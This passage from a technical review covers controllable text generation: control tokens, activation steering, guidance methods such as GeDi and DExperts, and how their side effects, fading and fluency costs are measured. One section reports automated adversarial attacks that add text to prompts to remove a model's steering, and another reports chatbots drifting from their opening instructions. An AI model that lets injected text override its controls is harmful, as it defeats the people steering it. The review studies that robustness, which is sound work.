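Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had a median side effect of 0.718, the best result among the models tested, which also included GPT-4.1, even though the prompts told the models to change nothing else. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in Llama 3.1 cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455, but larger models had only slightly smaller side effects. When asked for harder text, Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. Its total error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction and 0.535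 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions.

Chang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to reduce the total error in difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, lower than the 0.210 achieved by picking the best of 128 attempts by the original model. The average side effect didn't improve (0.147 before training, 0.160 after), although the earlier figure was low partly because the original model copied the source text 13.2% of the time.

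They also report that the trained model handles requests for opposite changes about as well as requests for matching ones, and take this as a sign that it controls the two attributes more independently. But the gap closed mainly because the side effect for matching changes, the easier requests, rose from 0.216 to 0.322. For opposite changes it barely moved, from 0.330 to 0.317.

Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a network's internal activity, has the same problem. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a model along one of two cultural dimensions moved it 0.72 to 0.81 times as far along the other.

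*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in three open models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation. In text from the unsteered models, the strongest pattern accounted for only 8.6% to 10.0%, so steering must have produced most of this structure.

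Correlations in the data can't explain all of these side effects. P(B | A) is greater than P(B) exactly when P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), and this condition is symmetric in A and B. So if a "thorough" token makes a perfectly trained model admit uncertainty more often, a token for admitting uncertainty must make it more thorough. But when Ong and colleagues used activation steering on one model, steering towards thoroughness increased admissions of uncertainty, while steering towards admitting uncertainty reduced thoroughness. Among the pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

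Ong and colleagues built a method that forecasts the side effects of steering without using any steered text. It correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged as large. A developer can make a much simpler first forecast for control tokens by counting, before training, how often the other attributes occur under each label. A model that fits the data well should reproduce those rates.

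## Why the surrounding text can override the token

A control token can have too little effect, which is the opposite problem from attribute leakage. This happens because the model also uses the text so far to predict what comes next. After three insults, a fourth is likely even if the user has set a "polite" token.

In Higuchi and colleagues' formula, a model without a control token averages its predictions over the possible sources, weighting each source f by p(f | context), its probability given the text so far. Castillo and colleagues point out that whoever writes the context therefore determines p(f | context). A few sentences in the style of Reddit make Reddit a more probable source, so the model writes more like Reddit. A control token should prevent this, because once the user has set f, the model no longer has to infer it from the context.

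A real network may not behave this way, because it learned to use the token only where doing so lowered the loss. Suppose half the training data comes from Wikipedia and half from Reddit, and the next word at some point is slang 30% of the time on Reddit and 2% of the time on Wikipedia.

| What the context reveals | Slang predicted without the token | Loss saved by using the token |
|---|---|---|
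| Nothing about the source | 16% | 0.123 bits |
| The source, with 99% certainty | 29.7% or 2.3% | 0.006 bits |

When the context nearly reveals the source, using the token reduces the training loss only a twentieth as much as it does otherwise. The model also rarely sees the token and context conflict in training, since only one in a hundred Reddit-like contexts carries the Wikipedia token. If a user sets that token after a Reddit-like passage, a model that has learned the data perfectly will write slang 2% of the time, and one that ignores the token will write it about 30% of the time. A real model's rate could be anywhere between the two.

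The total reduction in loss is also small. A choice between two equally common sources carries one bit of information, so the token can lower the expected loss on a whole document by at most one bit, however long the document is. By comparison, the average loss on a single token of text is about 4.6 bits at a perplexity of 24.

Label errors weaken the token further, as they did for provoked chatbots. If the context makes it 95% likely that a text is bad, a "good" token lowers that probability only to 83% when the labeller is 80% accurate, as in the earlier example.

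### Prompts that contradict the token

*DExperts* (2021), a paper on steering a model by combining its predictions with those of other models, tests CTRL under this kind of conflict. The prompts came from general web text and were grouped by the sentiment of GPT-2's continuations. Neutral prompts had led to about as many positive continuations as negative ones, while the others had led almost entirely to one sentiment. CTRL received its "Reviews" code with a rating of five stars for positive text or one star for negative text.

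After neutral prompts, CTRL produced text with the requested sentiment 62% of the time under either rating. After prompts with the opposite sentiment, the rate fell to 19% for positive text and 21% for negative text.

*DExperts* attributes the weak control to the training data, in which only Amazon reviews had star ratings. On other kinds of text, CTRL behaves much like an ordinary language model. This may explain the modest 62%, but it does not explain the drop to about 20% well. A version of GPT-2 was trained further, without tokens, on the most positive 2% of a web collection, which was the same kind of text as the prompts. It wrote positively 77% of the time after neutral prompts but only 14% after negative ones. So a contrary prompt can override what a model learned from selected data as well as what it learned from a token. The toxicity tokens fit this pattern, since they barely helped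 GPT-2 on toxic prompts.

### Fading with length

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which earlier text affects the next token through attention. The network gives every earlier token a score, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so the resulting weights add up to 1. Any new text therefore takes some weight from the control token. If all the scores were equal, a control phrase of four tokens would get 8% of the attention in a text of 50 tokens and 1% in a text of 400.

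In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this decline for prefixes, which were either short instructions such as "Very positive:" or learned vectors placed before the text. Most of these models had not been trained on tagged text, but a prefix affects the output through attention, as a control token does. In GPT-2, the prefix's share of attention fell roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text. The next table shows how often a classifier found the requested attribute in each half of the output from Air-Decoding, the strongest method they tested on GPT-2.

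| Length in tokens | Sentiment, first half, % | Sentiment, second half, % | Topic, first half, % | Topic, second half, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 93.5 | 86.1 |
| 512 | 92.5 | 74.9 | 88.2 | 74.9 |

Their correction raises the attention score of every token in the prefix:

new score = score + α × log(l / l_pre)

Here l is the length of the whole text so far, l_pre is the length of the prefix, and α sets the strength of the correction, which needs no training. Because the network exponentiates the scores, the correction multiplies the prefix's weight by (l / l_pre)^α before the division. For a four-token prefix in a text of 400 tokens, l / l_pre is 100. With α at ½, the multiplier is 10 and the prefix's share rises from 1% to about 9%. With α at 1, the share is about half and stays there as the text grows.

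| Method and length | Sentiment, uncorrected, % | Sentiment, corrected, % | Topic, uncorrected, % | Topic, corrected, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prefix, 64 tokens | 67.5 | 72.5 | 70.8 | 73.6 |
| Plain prefix, 512 tokens | 64.6 | 73.3 | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Air-Decoding, 64 tokens | 96.1 | 97.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Air-Decoding, 512 tokens | 89.1 | 94.3 | 81.2 | 84.1 |

Across three methods, five lengths and both tasks, accuracy rose in 29 of 30 cases. The exception was topic control at 128 tokens with the method not in the table, where accuracy fell from 83.3% to 79.1%. The text usually became less natural, however. On sentiment at 512 tokens, perplexity rose by about half for both methods in the table.

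Diluted attention seems to explain only part of the fading. Between 64 and 512 tokens, Air-Decoding's topic accuracy fell by 15 points without the correction and 12 with it. On sentiment, the correction halved the drop, from 7 points to 3.4. But for Air-Decoding, Yang and colleagues also raised the attention scores of the user's prompt in a second copy of the model that had no prefix. At 256 tokens, raising only the prefix's scores improved sentiment accuracy from 94.0% to 95.4% and left perplexity about the same. Raising the prompt's scores as well brought accuracy to 98.1%, so about two thirds of the gain came from a change that didn't increase attention to the prefix.

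They also tested three methods of reducing toxicity on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 203 difficult prompts. The correction lowered average toxicity in every setting, though sometimes by less than 0.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100. With the prefix "Very nontoxic:" on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correction lowered toxicity at 512 tokens from 36.5 to 33.7 but raised perplexity from 10.5 to 28.4. It strengthened an effect that had not been fading, since the uncorrected score was slightly higher at 64 tokens (38.2) than at 512.

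One result shows directly that the prompt and the prefix compete. In a method that steers away from a toxic prefix, the correction lowered toxicity from 28.2 to 27.1, but also raising the attention scores of the toxic prompts increased it to 35.2.

In conversations, length is a poorer guide to how much attention the opening instruction gets. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own instruction at the start, such as "Always reply in French." Over eight rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow the other copy's. In a smaller Llama 2, attention to the opening instruction stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply after the other copy spoke. If length alone were responsible,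 attention would have fallen steadily during the reply as well. This pattern fits the idea that text from someone else weakens an instruction more than the model's own text does, but it is suggestive at best, because Li and colleagues show it for a single attention head, one of the many parallel units that compute attention.

The decline may also level off. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1 during conversations of up to about ten turns. The gap fluctuated around a fixed level instead of growing. Much of that gap is probably the ordinary difference between a small model and GPT-4.1, which could hide a loss of control. The paper has more useful evidence on reminders. Restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the gap's estimated level for an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 20.4 to 17.6,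 and a second AI model rated the replies as better aligned with the goal.

### Hundreds of features instead of two labels

Castillo and colleagues tried to give the model a control signal worth using. A separate encoder, which the text cannot affect, processes a new list of features for each passage. The decoder attends to these features in a separate step, so they don't compete with the text for attention weight. The text still affects the output through ordinary attention and can outweigh the features.

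The features came from the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such activity down into many features with only a few active at once, produced 65,536 of them. An AI model discarded those that were inconsistent or hard to interpret, leaving 16,261. Castillo and colleagues then merged features with similar descriptions and selected 844 groups that together covered the training text well.

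In training, each passage came with a list of up to 48 of its most active features and up to 48 that it lacked, marked as absent. Such a list can carry far more information than a two-way label. A choice of 12 features from 844 could carry up to about 88 bits, though the real figure is lower because many features occur together and some can be predicted from the context. Castillo and colleagues prove that using the features can reduce the lowest achievable loss on a passage by exactly the amount of information they add about it beyond the context.

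Researchers made the context less informative so that the model would rely more on the control tokens. They cut the training documents at 15% of the boundaries between passages and shuffled the continuations, so that a passage about birds might lead into one about tax law. At each cut, they listed the features of the original continuation as absent. In a test with a model of about 400 million parameters, this made steering 12.2% stronger at the highest setting and did not change fluency.

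The main model, Mancelle-3B, has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 500 billion tokens in repeated passes over 54 billion tokens of web text. To steer it, a user gives examples of a concept or describes the concept in a sentence. A program converts this input into features and mixes them with the features the model predicts. At full strength, the requested features replace the predicted ones.

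### Steering, fluency and resistance to pressure

The test used 100 concepts, such as loans and mortgages, each paired with ten unrelated instructions. An AI judge scored the replies from 0 to 2 on how strongly they expressed the concept, how well they followed the instruction and how fluent they were. When Mancelle-3B was steered towards loans and asked why Kobe beef is expensive, its output described a cost "as hefty as the balance on a high-interest corporate loan".

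For comparison, Castillo and colleagues steered three ordinary models of similar size, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, with written instructions or activation steering. Pythia was the closest match to Mancelle-3B in size and training, and they fine-tuned it on most of the same conversations. Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 had each been trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. The table gives each method's scores at the setting where it expressed the concept most strongly.

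| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, features from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B, features from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, activation steering | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia, trained to follow steering prompts | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia, trained to follow feature lists in the prompt | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
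| Qwen2.5, prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5, activation steering | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.40 |
| SmolLM3, prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

Activation steering produced strong effects only by ruining the replies. Mancelle-3B steered about as strongly as a prompt steered Qwen2.5 or SmolLM3, but its text was less fluent. The best steering came from an ordinary model, a copy of Pythia further trained on 361,000 steered conversations with the concept written into the prompt. Mancelle-3B was trained on the same conversations but received the concept as features. Castillo and colleagues point out that the comparison favours this Pythia because its instructions had the same form in training and in the test, whereas Mancelle-3B trained on features of the reply. Even so, the result shows that strong steering doesn't require a separate encoder or special pretraining.

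The case for the encoder rests on what happens when other text opposes the control. In two automated tests, an attacker added text to the instruction to remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent. One attacker revised its wording through repeated trials, and the other was a model trained for the purpose. These are the concept scores for 50 of the concepts, at settings that balanced concept and fluency:

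| Model and method | Before | After repeated trials | After the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, features from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.33 |
| Mancelle-3B, features from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| Pythia, trained to follow steering prompts | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.14 |
| Pythia, trained to follow feature lists in the prompt | 1.26 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5, prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
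| Qwen2.5, activation steering | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| SmolLM3, prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Unsteered replies score about 0.3, so both attackers removed nearly all the effect of prompting Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3. Pythia trained to follow steering prompts still scored highest after the first attack, but it fell behind Mancelle-3B after the second. In a harsher test with direct access to the models' internals, Pythia's score fell to 0.56, while Mancelle-3B still scored 1.06 with features from examples and 0.97 with features from a description.

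The encoder protects only against pressure that comes through the text. Attacks that directly changed internal activity weakened Mancelle-3B about as much as they did the other models. All these scores depend on the AI judge, which gave the same concept score as a human in 60% of cases, compared with 54% agreement between two humans.

### The matched comparison at 400 million parameters

Pythia differs from Mancelle-3B in its data and architecture, so Castillo and colleagues also trained a smaller pair of models. Mancelle-400M has 412 million parameters and uses 2,074 features. The control model, trained with the same data and recipe, has 399 million parameters and no encoder.

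With features from examples, Mancelle-400M scored 1.51 for concept and 0.85 for fluency. The control model scored 0.76 for concept and 0.89 for fluency with a prompt, and 0.93 and 0.98 when it was fine-tuned separately for each concept. Activation steering raised its concept score to 1.43 but cut its fluency score to 0.05. After the attacks, Mancelle-400M still scored between 1.25 and 1.50 with features from examples, while no method on the control model scored above 0.83. However, the control model was steered less to begin with, and it kept about the same proportion of that steering as Mancelle-400M did.

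This comparison is good evidence for the whole recipe, but it can't show which part of it matters. The control never trained with the features in any form. Castillo and colleagues did not train a fairer baseline that received the same features during pretraining as ordinary control tokens in the text. The nearest substitute is the Pythia that learned to follow feature lists in its prompt. It steered about as well as Mancelle-3B did with features from a description but lost more under attack. Since its training included the features only from fine-tuning onward, the difference could come from their later introduction instead of the missing encoder. The small pair also lacks a control trained to follow steering prompts, which was the strongest baseline at 3 billion parameters.

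Making the small model controllable also reduced its general ability. On a combined score for knowledge, reasoning and coding, where random guessing counts as zero, Mancelle-400M reached 0.154 and the control model 0.221. The gap was smaller between the larger models, with Mancelle-3B at 0.317 and Pythia at 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute the larger model's deficit to repeating its data almost ten times. They repeated the data because labelling takes a lot of compute. It took 5% to 10% of their compute, and they estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much as pretraining.

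The three-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and no one has tested the method on a much larger one. The tests covered only replies of up to 128 tokens, which is too short to show whether the control fades with length. The features depend on which concepts Gemma had learned and how well its autoencoder separated them. One problem with converting a description into features is that when the description asked the model to avoid a concept, the model wrote about that concept more.

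Finally, the protection works only if someone sets the features. Otherwise the model predicts them from the context, so whoever writes the context again influences what kind of text comes next.

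## Strengthening the token, and the cost in fluency

A technique called guidance can strengthen a weak control token during generation. At each step, a program runs the model twice, once with the wanted token and once either without it or with the opposite token, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Guidance requires no further training, but it makes the text less varied and, at high strength, less natural.

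### The guidance formula

For each possible next word x, the program computes a score:

score(x) = log p(x | good) + w × [log p(x | good) − log p(x | bad)]

The program then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total. The resulting probabilities are proportional to p(x | good) × (p(x | good) / p(x | bad))^w. At w = 0, the program generates text with the "good" token alone.

Suppose that three words could come next.

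| | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under "bad" | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Under "good" | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Guided, w = 1 | 70.9% | 28.7% | 0.35% |
| Guided, w = 5 | 98.4% | 1.6% | Almost 0% |

The ratios are 2.5, 1.125 and 0.125. With w = 1, the products are 1.25, 0.506 and 0.006, so the third word falls from 5% to about 0.35%. With w = 5, the second word nearly disappears too, although it was almost as likely as the first under "good". Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely words, falls from 2.4 to 1.9 at w = 1 and 1.1 at w = 5. If every choice is this narrow, the program will write nearly the same text each time.

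Guidance can partly undo random labelling errors. In the earlier example of a labeller with 80% accuracy, 2.7% of the text under "good" was bad, compared with 31% under "bad". Applying the formula to whole texts with w = 1 lowers the 2.7% to 0.17%, and guiding towards "bad" instead raises the 31% to 88%. Word-by-word guidance only approximates this. If the errors follow a pattern, such as a bias against a dialect, guidance amplifies the pattern.

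Guidance also amplifies attribute leakage, because the formula exaggerates every difference between the tokens. If a formal greeting has a probability of 80% under "polite" and 30% under the other token, guidance with w = 1 raises the 80% to 97%.

### A small tagged model that steers a large one

The tagged model can steer another model instead of writing the text itself. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021) trained a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters on film reviews, with one token for positive reviews and another for negative ones, then used it to steer the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

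For each possible next word, the small model's two predictions give the probability that the text is positive:

p(positive | x) = p(x | positive) / [p(x | positive) + p(x | negative)]

The program raises this value to a chosen power and multiplies it by the large model's probability for x. (The full method applies the calculation to the whole text so far and adjusts for its length.) In the paper's example, the text so far is "The party was". The small model gives "amazing" 9% under the positive token and 1% under the negative one, so the value for "amazing" is 0.9. It gives "cinematic" 20% under both, because it was trained on many film reviews, so the value for "cinematic" is 0.5. Comparing the two probabilities cancels the small model's bias towards film vocabulary, and the large model supplies the grammar and the subject.

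To test this, Krause and colleagues had several systems continue the openings of 50 book chapters. Human readers thought 61% of the continuations looked like film reviews when the small model wrote them itself, but fewer than 5% did when it steered the large model. The readers also rated positivity and fluency from 1 to 5. All the systems in the table picked the most probable word at each step, with a penalty for repetition.

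| System and requested sentiment | Positivity | Fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large GPT-2, none | 3.16 | 4.35 | 10.4 |
| GeDi, positive | 3.73 | 4.43 | 12.8 |
| GeDi, negative | 2.15 | 4.06 | 14.2 |
| Small tagged model alone, positive | 3.13 | 3.83 | 14.7 |
| Small tagged model alone, negative | 2.30 | 3.68 | 14.3 |
| CTRL, positive | 2.85 | 3.99 | 9.7 |
| CTRL, negative | 2.87 | 4.07 | 9.7 |

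GeDi changed the sentiment in both directions. Fluency did not drop in the positive direction and fell by about 0.3 points in the negative one. CTRL's star ratings did not change the sentiment, and 27% of its continuations resembled Amazon reviews. Part of GeDi's advantage over the small model alone must come from generating the text with the large GPT-2, which has more than four times as many parameters.

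The same method reduced toxicity on 100 prompts chosen because they tend to provoke it. Readers judged 60% of the large GPT-2's continuations toxic without guidance and 27% with it, while fluency rose from 4.32 to 4.47. For GPT-3, which Krause and colleagues could use only through OpenAI's interface, toxicity fell from 57% to 21% and fluency from 4.32 to 4.23.

GeDi also makes a tagged model less restricted to the codes in its training data. In a version for topics, each training text began with "true" or "false", to mark whether the topic word that came next matched the text. A user can request a new topic by putting a new word in the topic word's place. Krause and colleagues trained on three news topics, leaving out sport, and got text about sport 62% of the time with guidance, compared with 12% when the tagged model wrote alone. For world news, the rates were only 30% and 28%.

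### Guidance from ordinary prompts

The contrast can come from written prompts, with no tagged training at all. Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues (2024), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted a method from image generators that compares a model's predictions with and without the prompt:

score(x) = log p(x) + γ × [log p(x | prompt) − log p(x)]

This is the guidance formula with no prompt as the "bad" condition and γ = w + 1. Image generators need special training to work without a prompt, but ordinary language models already make sensible predictions when the opening of a text is missing. A model trained only on tagged text may not, so this form of guidance is another reason to leave some training text untagged.

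Sanchez and colleagues tested the method on a chatbot that often ignored its standing instructions. They contrasted an instruction, such as one to write a sad response, with the chatbot's default instruction. At w = 2, people thought the guided reply followed the instruction better in 75% of comparisons and preferred it for relevance to the user's question in 52%, so the stronger instruction did not make the chatbot ignore the user. These percentages are imprecise because 71 people cast 611 votes across six strengths. The voters did not rate fluency.

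Other tasks tolerated much less guidance. On arithmetic problems that the model solved step by step, the quality of the reasoning fell when w exceeded 0.5. On the HumanEval programming problems, a model with 350 million parameters gave these results:

| Guidance | Solved in one attempt, % | Solved at least once in 100 attempts, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| w = 0.1 | 11.8 | 20.1 |
| w = 0.5 | 10.9 | 18.3 |
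| w = 1 | 8.6 | 17.6 |

At w = 0.1, a single attempt at a programming problem was slightly more likely to succeed, but 100 attempts solved fewer problems because they were more alike. (The paper prints identical figures for its two larger programming models, presumably by mistake, so those figures can't confirm this.) Guidance also nearly doubles the computation, since it requires two predictions for every word. Sanchez and colleagues answer that it improves results about as much as doubling the model's size would.

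Prompts can also replace both control tokens. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen, 2022) used one prompt full of kind sentences and another of about 900 tokens full of insults. It ran GPT-2 with each prompt and once with neither, then combined the three predictions using GeDi's formula. Stronger guidance lowered toxicity and generally raised perplexity. The effect was weaker on larger models.

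Because the long prompts took a lot of computation to process, Wingate and colleagues trained short sequences of vectors to reproduce the prompts' effect. A single vector often worked best, giving lower toxicity than the full prompt at the same perplexity. They suspect that a single vector can hold only the general quality of the prompt and loses the details. In effect, they made a control token for an already trained model in one to four hours on one graphics processor, without labelling any data.

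### PPLM, DExperts and activation steering

PPLM also works on a finished model, but it needs a classifier. Before each word, it calculates which small change to the network's internal activity would raise the classifier's score and makes that change, repeating the process up to ten times. In speed tests by Krause and colleagues, PPLM took 3.1 seconds per token, compared with 0.095 for GeDi and 0.06 for the unsteered model.

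DExperts uses two extra language models without control tokens. One trains on text that has the wanted attribute, the other on text that has its opposite. The program adds their difference to the prediction of a base model:

score(x) = log p_base(x) + α × [log p_wanted(x) − log p_opposite(x)]

*DExperts* used a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters as its base model. It trained the toxicity models on online comments that people had rated, and each sentiment model on about 4,000 film reviews. It compared several methods on continuations of up to 20 words.

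| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation, % | Perplexity, toxicity test | Positive text after neutral prompts, % | Positive text after negative prompts, % | Perplexity, sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 51.8 | 32.6 | 52.7 | 8.7 | 142.1 |
| GeDi | 21.7 | 60.0 | 86.0 | 26.8 | 58.4 |
| DExperts | 12.8 | 32.4 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 45.8 |

DExperts gave the strongest control in both tests, at a lower perplexity than GeDi. It needs little data because the base model can already produce fluent text. After about three minutes of training on only about 650 toxic comments and an equal amount of non-toxic text, it reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. But even with the strongest guidance, only a third of the continuations of negative prompts were positive, so strengthening the contrast does not fully overcome an opposing context.

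The "opposite" model matters a great deal. Steering away from negative text can still produce neutral text. When the program did only that, with the base model also serving as the "wanted" model, it produced positive text 61% of the time after neutral prompts and 4% after negative ones.

Activation steering takes less compute than any of these methods, but in tests by Castillo and colleagues it produced strong effects only when it also ruined the replies.

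### How the text gets worse

Most methods apply the same steering strength at every position, including those where the attribute doesn't belong. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, had PPLM write about the military after the words "The potato". At low strength, it wrote about Europe's favourite vegetable. At three times that strength, it called the potato "one of the world's first war weapons" and ended with "it was war war for war". After the word "first", the unsteered model's most likely continuations were about vegetables and crops, but PPLM ranked "war" highest.

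Steering toward positive sentiment produced a similar failure. One steered text began "My dog died when I gave him a wonderful surprise gift!" A classifier that responds to positive words may rate this sentence as positive, but it isn't the comfort a user would want.

The formula makes such misplaced words likely. If the three-word example had a rare fourth word, with a probability of 0.1% under "good" and 0.001% under "bad", its ratio would be 100, and its guided probability would be about 5% at w = 1 and 73% at w = 2. Estimates for rare words are also the least reliable, because the training data contains few examples of them. DExperts limits this problem by keeping only the base model's most likely words, which together make up 90% of the probability, before applying the guidance.

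CAT-PAW, a method by Gu and colleagues, instead varies the strength by position. The simpler version adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to a list of words with the attribute, divides the sum by a threshold, and multiplies the controller's usual strength by the result. With a threshold of 5%, for instance, the controller works at a fifth of its usual strength where those words total 1%, and at double strength where they total 10%.

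With the adjustment, each increase of ten percentage points in a classifier's average score for positive sentiment came with a rise in perplexity of 5.7 instead of 13.7 for PPLM, 3.6 instead of 8.2 for GeDi and 3.0 instead of 6.5 for DExperts. At each method's best setting, people's ratings of fluency rose by 0.3 points or less, while their ratings of how well the text expressed the sentiment rose in every case. Much of the loss of fluency therefore comes from applying control in the wrong places.

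Losing variety leads to repetition and generic replies. Once a word such as "war" appears, a language model is more likely to use it again, and guidance adds to that tendency. If a few safe phrases have the best ratio of good to bad, strong guidance selects them whatever the user wrote. Training can narrow the output even before guidance, as it did in Korbak and colleagues' tagged models and in Quark when it trained on only its best texts.

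A shortage of examples also reduces fluency. Splitting a dataset among many tokens leaves less text for learning each one, and a model trained on a narrow set tends to imitate that set. The model trained on positive film reviews for DExperts tended to turn any subject towards films, and by itself it wrote text with a perplexity of 64.3, more than twice that of unsteered GPT-2. Fluency suffered much less when DExperts used only the difference between this model's predictions and those of the negative model.

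### What perplexity and human ratings miss

Perplexity is low for predictable text, including repetition and clichés. In the book test, CTRL had a lower perplexity than the unsteered large GPT-2, although readers found it less fluent. Steering can also raise perplexity without making the text worse. If GPT-2 seldom writes cheerful text after a gloomy opening, even a good cheerful continuation will have a high perplexity under GPT-2.

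Average perplexity can also mislead, because one broken text can raise it greatly. A text with a perplexity of 100,000 adds about 1,000 to the average of a hundred texts. *DExperts* attributes PPLM's high average in the sentiment test to occasional failures of this kind, so that average is a poor measure of PPLM's typical output.

People notice nonsense even when a language model assigns it a high probability, but they usually read one text at a time, so they can't tell from one fluent reply that the system gives the same reply to everyone. The engagingness ratings for Dinan's chatbot had this limitation too.

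Ratings also depend on the prompts, the instructions to the raters and the other texts in the comparison, so they are useful for comparing methods within a study but not across studies. Readers gave PPLM 4.37 out of 5 for fluency when it wrote positive continuations of book chapters, but 2.73 when Gu and colleagues had it write positively about a dead dog and awful food. GeDi scored 4.43 in the first study and 2.88 in the second.

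Counting distinct word sequences helps detect repetition. If a system writes 1,000 three-word sequences and 700 of them are distinct, its score is 70%. Longer texts repeat more sequences by chance, so a fair comparison needs texts of equal length.

### Twelve systems under common conditions

Lorandi and Belz tried to remove such differences between studies. They searched the literature for systems that control sentiment, topic or required keywords, and kept those with available code and trained models. They added two widely used systems from outside their search and two chatbots that follow written instructions, Falcon with 40 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 70 billion.

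The 7,231 prompts came from four collections. Every system generated one text for each combination of prompt and attribute value, and the researchers repeated this with three random seeds. Three classifiers scored the sentiment or topic, and the final figure was the average of their scores. Using a single classifier can change the ranking. GeDi's sentiment control, for example, was 97.6% by one classifier and 81.0% by another.

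For fluency, they used a score called SLOR:

SLOR = [log p(text) − log p_freq(text)] / number of tokens

Here p_freq is the probability of the same words based only on how common each one is. Subtracting it avoids penalising a text for using rare words. Higher scores are better. The table gives the results for six systems, including Prior CTG, which steers GPT-2 with learned vectors placed before the text. The chatbots received an instruction but no examples.

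| System | Correct sentiment, % | SLOR, sentiment | Correct topic, % | SLOR, topic | Distinct three-word sequences, topic, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Not tested | Not tested | 40.6 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| GeDi | 91.2 | 11.5 | 84.0 | 11.5 | 89.1 |
| Prior CTG | 92.6 | 12.0 | 84.3 | 11.1 | 76.5 |
| PPLM | 73.8 | 12.9 | 72.1 | 13.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2, instruction | 90.7 | 12.9 | 55.6 | 13.4 | 59.4 |
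| Falcon, instruction | 79.8 | 12.7 | 45.9 | 12.8 | 64.3 |

In topic control, the two systems with the strongest control had the lowest fluency scores, while CTRL had the weakest control and the highest fluency. CTRL's output was also extremely repetitive, but this did not lower its SLOR score. Lorandi and Belz attribute the low variety to CTRL's strong reliance on its control codes.

The settings may explain it at least as well. CTRL could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 100 for GeDi and the chatbots and 50 for PPLM and Prior CTG. The study lists no sampling settings for CTRL, so CTRL may have picked the most probable word at every step, which encourages repetition.

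The topics also favored some systems over others. CTRL has no code for sport, so the researchers used its "Fitness" code, and found no match for world news. PPLM had a setting only for science and technology, the topic on which all the systems scored highest. The three classifiers were trained on the same collection of news articles as GeDi's topic model. CTRL's low score is decent evidence that its codes transfer badly to other people's categories, but not that control tokens are inherently weaker than the other methods.

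The researchers could compare their results with those in the original papers for six systems, excluding CTRL and GeDi. They averaged the scores from their classifiers, while each original paper had used only one classifier.

| System and attribute | Original paper, % | Re-test, % |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
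| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |

The collapse of DExperts almost certainly results from a mistake in the re-test. The study lists α as 0, which removes the steering term and leaves plain GPT-2. Plain GPT-2 continues neutral prompts like these positively half the time, and the re-test found 50.5% for DExperts.

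This one error greatly lowers the overall correlation that Lorandi and Belz report between the original and new scores. The correlation is 0.31 with DExperts included and 0.74 for the remaining seven pairs. Four of these seven scores fell and three rose, so the original scores look somewhat unreliable but not systematically inflated.

Lorandi and Belz's sentiment results don't support their further conclusion that specialised systems consistently beat general chatbots. A plain instruction to Llama 2 came within two points of the best specialised system and had a higher fluency score than GeDi, DisCup or Prior CTG. The specialised systems had a clear lead on topic, subject to the problems with the categories, and one of them was far better at including every required keyword.

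### When a token is still worth training

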